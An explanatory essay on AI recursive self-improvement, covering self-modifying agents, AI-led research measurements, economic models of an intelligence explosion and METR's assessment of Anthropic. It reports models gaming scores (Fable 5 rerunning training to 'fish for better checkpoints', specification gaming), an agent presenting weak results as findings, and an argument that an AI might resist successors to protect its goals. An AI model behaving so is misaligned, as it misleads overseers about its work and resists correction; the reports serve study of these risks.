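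The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and the system could not alter its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The improved code was also useful with other models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one.

Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well whole lineages of agents perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

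### Training on its own output

Nobody understands a large model's weights well enough to improve them by editing the numbers one at a time, so a model can improve its own weights only through more training. It can generate the training data itself.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is the classic example. It began with random weights and the rules of each game. For every position, its network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. A search then explored many continuations and chose a move that was usually better than the network's first guess. Training adjusted the weights to bring the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. Using thousands of specialised chips to play games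 against itself, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training.

The same principle can work for language models. A model makes many attempts at a problem, or reasons at length on one attempt, and a checker selects the answers that work. Training then makes the model more likely to produce such answers straight away. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that developers' current methods already improve models this way.

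The selection step is essential because a model's unfiltered output contains its mistakes along with its knowledge, and training on it reinforces both. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained naively on their own output stop improving and can degenerate. In AlphaZero, the search and the result of each game provided information that the network did not already have.

Engineers write the training program for AlphaZero or a typical language model, decide when to run it, and store the weights. A superintelligence might well be able to run its own training, but it would need access to its weights and a large amount of compute.

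### Better data, chips and software

An AI system can also make it cheaper to develop AI in general. It might write simulated worlds for training other models, design faster chips, or reduce the time that existing chips spend idle. Data has become more important because developers' demand for text is growing faster than people write it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found improvements to circuits in production chips, but chips are the slowest of these inputs to improve because a factory still has to make each new design.

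Software is the easiest to improve and test. The AI system looks for the slowest steps of a training run, rewrites one, runs the training again and keeps the change if the run is faster and the resulting model is just as good. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train a small image-recognition network as quickly as possible. Anthropic's model Fable set a new record, partly by changing how the chip launches and combines operations, which saves time without altering what the network learns. Two slightly older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, started from an earlier record and mostly made small adjustments. The most useful was shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

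Such improvements are useful to anyone who trains a model, including the AI's own developer. But a saving on a very small network may not carry over to a large one, because large training runs spend much of their time moving data between thousands of chips.

### Designing and training a successor

Developers usually get a much better model by training a new one. Researchers propose changes to the network's design, its data or its training procedure. Because a full training run costs too much to repeat, they test each idea on small models and see which ones still help as the models get larger. Engineers then write the code for the full run, monitor it for weeks or months and carry out the later stages of training, called post-training. An AI system that produced its successor without help would have to do all of this and decide which ideas were worth testing.

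Models already do parts of it. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model called Luna, saving researchers several weeks (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page safety and capability report does not mention this. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Sol's instructions as fairly underspecified, so Sol probably made many of the detailed decisions. However, Luna was not a more capable successor to Sol.

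Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the US stock-market regulator that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures do not show that research went 45 times faster, because people can write far more code without having better ideas to test.

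Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a broader measure, the share of AI research that AI carries out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

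By this measure Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. The rise may exaggerate the underlying change. If many tasks were just below the threshold for "leads" in February, a modest improvement would have pushed them over it together. The models that rated the work also belong to the same family as the models that did it, and Anthropic says it plans to have outside evaluators check the figures.

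### Tests of research ability

Independent tests measure more directly how good models are at AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests "research taste", the judgement needed to choose and interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described its experiments in words, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

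The models' scores measured how efficiently they used experimental compute. If the best expert reached a result after 40 hours of chip time and a model reached it after 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. Because there were only eight problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, most of it salary. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of compute, had doubled only every 14.6 months.

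Jaffe and Sherburn then had another model judge the originality of 540 solutions. Some adjusted a known recipe, some combined known methods and some altered a known method, but none contained a newly invented component. Neither did the human experts' solutions, of which 20% adjusted a recipe, 72% combined methods and 8% altered one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, so the test is weak evidence about whether people are better at inventing.

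Models have also beaten people at fixing specific faults in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a target model, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target for about half an hour and checked its scores on safety benchmarks. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not help.

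Epoch AI set the harder task of inventing a new training method. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 a problem that human researchers had addressed in a recent paper neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers' solution was a technique by which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

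Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but they still had trouble carrying out its idea and fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the human technique. Fable 5.1 tried to, but gave up after several experiments went badly.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent running on Opus 4.8 could carry out whole research projects. They gave it the central question from each of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for running the model and a further budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But it tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It then presented weak negative results as findings,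 although it had spent less than half of its budget for running the model.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But nearly all the same weaknesses appeared when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were not limited to one model.

The results are consistent with each other if the models are much better at raising a score than at deciding what to score. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems and the safety benchmarks gave quick, clear scores. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Epoch's test did supply a score, but small adjustments could not raise it far enough. This evidence will date quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real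 research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### The evaluation problem

To improve itself repeatedly, an AI system must be able to tell which changes make it better. AlphaZero could be judged by the results of its games, the Darwin Gödel Machine by programming tests and Fable by a clock. No comparable score exists for general intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. If the score cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones, the process keeps changes more or less at random, and the system stops improving or gets worse.

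Random variation alone can mislead an AI system that is trying to improve itself. Suppose a training method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than average, even though all ten used the same method. An AI system that always kept the best run and trusted its score would report progress even when the method had not improved.

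Both models did something close to this in Epoch's test. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the lucky ones. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved set of weights). In TasteVal, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

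A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with better programming scores is also better at improving itself. But the skills its agents developed were partly specific to the test they evolved on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, while the one that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5%, little more than the original agent's 20.0%. The write-up of Fable's speed record also reports specification gaming, which means meeting the literal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose.

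Jaffe and Sherburn tested how the models perform when they can't see the score. In versions of four problems, they told the models that a hidden test existed but not what it measured. Efficiency relative to the best expert fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few problems, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts could see the score while they worked, so the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. Both models built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's tests were often poor predictors of the real results.

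Even an accurate verdict may not be enough to make an AI agent improve its work. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never accepted one, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly added caveats and kept the same approach.

The problem is likely to get harder as AI systems become more capable than the people who assess them. A superintelligence's best research plan might look mistaken to every expert who reads it. The system's owners could still judge the plan by its results, such as whether a new model predicts experiments better, but results can take months. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed splitting a hard task into parts that a weaker but trusted system can handle, a method he calls iterated amplification. Genewein and colleagues list this as a possible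 approach and expect AI to help write and run evaluations, but they regard the problem as unsolved.

### Whether training a successor counts as self-improvement

If one model designs and trains another, the first model's weights don't change, so it has improved a different model. Genewein and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the process of improvement acts on itself, without claiming that the improved system is the same one as before. The Darwin Gödel Machine is self-improving only in this sense, because each round creates a modified copy and leaves the parent in the archive.

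For the growth of AI's abilities, the important question is whether the improved system does the next round of improving. Whether it counts as "the same system" matters more for whether an AI would want to take part. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that an AI with goals of its own would need some assurance that they would survive retraining. An AI judges its options by its current goals. A more capable successor with different goals would pursue those instead, possibly against its predecessor's wishes, so the predecessor would have a reason not to create it.

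The Gödel machine avoids this difficulty in theory, because it judges every rewrite by its current utility function. A neural network has no explicit utility function to copy. Training shapes its goals indirectly, and tests reveal only its behaviour. An AI trying to pass on its goals to a successor would therefore face much the same problem as human developers trying to give a model their own goals. Chen and colleagues' agents show that current models can change another model's measured behaviour, and that the changes can carry over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But a successor could behave well on every benchmark and still have different goals.

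How much this would hold back self-improvement depends on the AI and on the method. A system that only carries out its developer's instructions has no goals of its own to protect. One that does have goals could begin by rewriting its scaffold or speeding up its chips, neither of which changes its weights. It might also accept some risk of changed goals if it expected a rival to overtake it otherwise. The argument gives a reason an AI might choose not to build a successor, but it does not show that the AI would be unable to build one.

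Eric Drexler described an arrangement of AI services in which AI could improve without any system having the goal of improving itself. One service might write training code, another generate data, another design chips and another test the results. Each would make the others' work easier, and people would decide which to combine and what to build with them. The collection would improve recursively, although no single service would rewrite itself or choose its successor. AI companies in 2026 work roughly this way, with models writing the code, running many of the experiments and grading one another's output while staff set the direction.

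## Whether self-improvement would keep accelerating

AI systems already help improve AI. People who expect an "intelligence explosion" think this process would speed itself up until it produced a superintelligence. For that to happen, each improvement would have to bring the next one sooner, even as the easiest improvements ran out.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. It has four steps:

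1. An "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

The argument for an explosion also needs the premise that the returns to research do not fall too fast. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good expected, but even an endless series levels off about 21% above the first.

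*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this premise into a condition that data could test, and separates three ideas that people often confuse. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. In an intelligence explosion, strictly defined, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, though many other writers use the term loosely for any self-sustaining acceleration that ends far above human ability. Good's premises support only the first of these ideas, that AI research is automatable.

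### A model of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, in which the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on what people have already found. Past discoveries can speed up research by providing better tools, or slow it by using up the easy ideas. An elasticity measures the balance as the percentage change in the rate of discovery when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, that change is less than 1%, so firms need more and more researchers to keep growth steady.

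AI research has an extra loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and adding the direct effect of past discoveries gives the total:

total elasticity = effect of past discoveries + (capability's response to efficiency × discovery's response to capability)

The total determines what would happen if a company stopped hiring and adding chips. The growth rate is each year's improvement as a share of the existing level, so if algorithmic efficiency doubles, yearly improvement has to double to keep the growth rate the same.

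| Total elasticity | Yearly improvement after efficiency doubles | Growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as large | Falls by 29% | Progress fizzles out |
| 1 | Twice as large | Stays the same | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as large | Rises by 41% | Self-sustaining acceleration |

AI progress can continue even if the total is below 1, because companies are hiring more people and buying more chips. It can continue for as long as someone pays for this growth.

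### Estimating the strength of the loop

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and AI researchers into one quantity, research effort. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if:

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1%. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Algorithmic efficiency, the number of staff at leading companies and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.

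They base their measure of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They define capability as e, the base of natural logarithms, raised to the power of that score. The elasticity of capability with respect to effective compute is about 6.5, so tripling effective compute adds about seven points to the index. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in training compute.

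They had almost no direct evidence of how much research effort rises with capability, so they worked out how much it would have to rise for self-improvement to keep accelerating. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise the company's research productivity by about 15%.

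The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI to engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The condition then gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.585, well below 1.

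Even a loop of that strength would speed up progress considerably. Each improvement from extra staff or chips would lead to a second one 58.5% as large, which would lead to a third 58.5% as large as the second, and so on. The whole series would add up to about 2.4 times the original improvement.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood considers this very unlikely. If the true gain was twofold, the gain per point is about 4.4%, and the product falls to 0.29. Labour is also only part of research effort, so a gain in people's productivity overstates the gain in research as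 a whole.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be growing, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The return to research is uncertain too. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole process, and a lower estimate of 2.5 times for the first stage of the largest training runs. With their other numbers held fixed, the result depends on which estimate is used.

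| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed | Product if the gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 0.585 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.23 |

With the highest estimate, AI progress would already have passed the threshold. That row probably overstates the return on each unit of research effort, because effort may also have grown faster than the threefold rate in the calculation, which would make the return lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

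Older data on the trade-off between better models and more copies provide another estimate of how much research effort rises with capability. They imply that a one-point gain on the index is worth as much as running about 16% to 35% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. To reach the threshold, a company would need to spend about half its research budget this way if the figure is 35%, and all of it if the figure is 16%. Companies do not publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

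### Temporary spurts and narrow skills

The elasticities can also change as AI improves. AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts that later stall. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model. If AI made one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total compute needed would still fall only by about half. Further progress would depend on improving the other process.

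A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit. If the code that runs on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. AI is likely to help most with improvements that people can check easily, such as code that makes a finished model run faster. It is likely to help less with new network designs, whose value may become clear only after a large training run. Fable's speed record for training a small network was easy to check.

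Acceleration might also be confined to narrow skills. The loop requires AI to get better at finding better algorithms, but not at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Models could improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while improving slowly at work that depends on scarce data or human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

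A narrow acceleration might lead to a superintelligence, though it would not produce one by itself. For example, a narrow system optimizing for a benchmark score might discover how to make models learn from very few examples after training. That discovery would be useful in every field.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research at a leading company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

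METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

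Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including the latest unreleased models raises this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also notes that the unreleased models do not fit an account one could argue for from public models alone, that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The best models also already get most of the answers right on Anthropic's benchmarks, so those benchmarks measure further progress poorly.

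METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

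Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which are needed to put better numbers into Cunningham and colleagues' condition. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

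Anthropic had reached a similar figure. Its public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The agreement adds only a little support, because both estimates depend on Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

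### Why a doubled rate is not enough

METR's finding makes it hard to deny that AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but it does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself. To be self-sustaining, the acceleration would have to continue with staff and compute held fixed, and Anthropic kept adding both.

A loop well below the threshold could double the rate of progress. If its strength were 0.5, every improvement from extra staff or chips would lead to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on. Together these would add up to twice the original improvement, so progress would speed up until it was twice as fast as without the loop, and then stay at that rate. If the company stopped growing, progress would slow down. With a year of data on the speed of progress, this would be hard to distinguish from the early part of a real explosion.

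Something other than AI labour may also explain part of the doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that faster growth in training compute was not the cause but thinks growth in experimental compute probably contributed. Part of the gain may also have come from a new source of easy improvements, which could raise the rate of progress for a while without AI doing any of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score.

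Tadepalli's main objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while people who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt a later step. They think that a system better than any human at AI research would still lack data on other kinds of work, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating more research tasks will make AI progress much faster. He points to programming, where many people expected in 2025 that software companies' output would grow enormously once AI wrote nearly all their code. Many teams have now reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster and still need people. He expects research to follow the same pattern, with AI taking over every task that someone can specify and people handling the work in between. METR's finding is some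 evidence against this view, since it concerns how fast models improved, not the amount of code or the number of tasks. But it covers only one company and relies on benchmarks of well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that a doubled rate of progress is a much bigger change than it sounds, because AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two.

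Capability depends on effective compute, which grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If the two had contributed equally to that growth and only algorithmic progress sped up, it would have to become three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas. If experimental compute is fixed, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

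Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers has kept growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten.

This means each researcher would do ten days of work each day. This speedup would be worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because large teams spend much of their time coordinating. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. But self-reports have been unreliable before, as the doubts about the fourfold figure show, and Cotra calls the estimate "very uncertain".

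The extrapolation assumes that as models get better, they speed up researchers even more, which produces better models sooner. Continuing this "naively", in Cotra's word, leads to superintelligence within a year. The conclusion depends on METR's estimate being right, on AI causing most of the acceleration, on labour and experimental compute being equally important, and on each gain in capability continuing to multiply researchers' output.

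Good's argument needs the assumption about compounding, but he left it out. By Cotra's reasoning, AI's contribution has to grow just to keep progress at twice its old rate. Progress speeds up further only if that contribution grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. If METR is right about what caused the doubling, AI's contribution has grown that fast recently, but this doesn't show that it will keep doing so for another year.

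Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described a rapid intelligence explosion, made a similar forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They think an AI system will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that one will beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. Superintelligence in the strict sense is a higher bar, because it requires beating large groups of experts and not just individuals.

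METR's report was the biggest influence on their forecast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 at under 4%. They estimate that it is now doing so. Extrapolating from this by different methods, they get dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these dates are projections from recent trends, and several share the same starting point. If METR's estimate is too high, they will all be too early.

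### Forethought's case and Thorstad's objections

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has had to grow to improve it. It finds that software has probably improved faster. If so, the first systems that could fully automate AI development might produce far better ones within months, even with no new chips.

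This comparison is another way to express the return to research. With full automation, making models twice as efficient to run lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the return to research is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, and the next round of improvement is larger. If the return is below 1, each round is smaller than the last. Forethought's argument is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop was too weak in 2026, when people still did much of the research. But Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, so a small error in either direction would change whether improvement speeds up or slows down.

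The philosopher David Thorstad makes the opposite case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He considers it an extraordinary claim, needing correspondingly strong evidence, that intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond the human level. One of his reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that steadily doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

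The finding is less damaging than it looks. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of effort still went with about five doublings of density, a return far above 1. The chip industry had no explosion because denser chips did little of the research on the next generation, so the feedback loop was weak. Chips may be an unusually favourable example, though, and Thorstad could fairly reply that a high return over four decades does not show that it would last through an explosion.

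Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. The Epoch index follows the same pattern, rising by about seven points each time effective compute triples. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how much each point increases research productivity. If each point makes research 15% more productive, a seven-point rise multiplies productivity by about 2.7, and a steady rise in the index makes productivity grow exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the feedback loop does not depend on the scale they use to measure capability.

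His objections about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer because they do not depend on average returns. A single input that AI cannot increase, most likely compute, could stop the process even if everything else went well.

### Whether compute would be a bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a round of research takes five days of thinking and programming and five days of running experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming instantaneous, each round would still take five days, so research would only double in speed. A company that could not get more chips could not speed up its research any further.

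How serious this is depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Cotra assumes that a hundred times as much labour makes research ten times as fast with the same chips, and that adding labour can keep speeding it up without limit. If labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, more labour makes no difference once the chips are fully occupied. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question by studying how AI companies' use of labour and compute changed with the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

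The bottleneck also raises the return to research that Forethought's argument requires. If research effort rises only with the square root of labour, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by 41%, and the return to research would have to exceed 2, not 1, for acceleration to continue on fixed compute. Better AI researchers would lower this requirement, because each would contribute more than an older one. They can also get more from each experiment, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests.

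Davidson, of Forethought, thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of the bottleneck view, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". His argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that growth in experimental compute contributed to the speed-up, because the doubling would then not be due to labour alone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

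A separate problem is that some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. Past that limit, new algorithms would be useless until someone built more data centres. Data on past progress show larger gains at larger scales, but researchers may have found such algorithms because their companies kept buying more chips and wanted methods suited to larger runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, though no one knows how many exist.

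Training a large model also often takes weeks or months. Forethought considers this and the fixed supply of compute the two main obstacles to an explosion. It expects both to slow progress but thinks AI could work around them. AI researchers could run smaller experiments, improve existing models without starting again, or use efficiency gains to shorten training. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a model also lets a company train that model in half the time on the same chips, but the company then can't use the saving to train a better model.

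More capable models bring in more revenue and investment, which developers can spend on data and on chips to ease a shortage of compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. They expect the economic loop to work more slowly, and the cost of further growth might eventually exceed what the economy can support.

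An experiment could settle much of the dispute over experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though less so with AI agents in place of human researchers. An even cheaper option would be for the company to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

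## Running many copies at high speed

A company that has trained one AI researcher can keep starting new instances of it until it runs out of chips. A human research team grows much more slowly, because each new scientist needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education.

### What software has that brains lack

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. AI systems in 2026 already have most of them, at least in part.

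| Advantage | In the systems of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | A language model can take in several books in seconds |
| Faster thinking | Developers can speed up a model's output or have it pursue several lines of reasoning at once |
| Larger memory | Models have memorised large parts of the internet, but still have trouble with very long inputs |
| Moving between computers | An operator can stop an instance on one machine and continue it on another |
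| Exact copying | An operator can duplicate an instance along with everything it has read and written so far |
| Shared learning | Copies pool what they learn during training, but mostly not afterwards |

Exact copying is useful because it includes memory. Most of a language model's information about its current task is in its context, the text it has read and written since it started. A developer can have one instance spend a day studying a large program, save its context, and start a hundred instances from that point, each with a different part of the program to fix. If an instance goes wrong, the developer can restart it from the saved version. The developer can also pause an instance for any length of time without harm.

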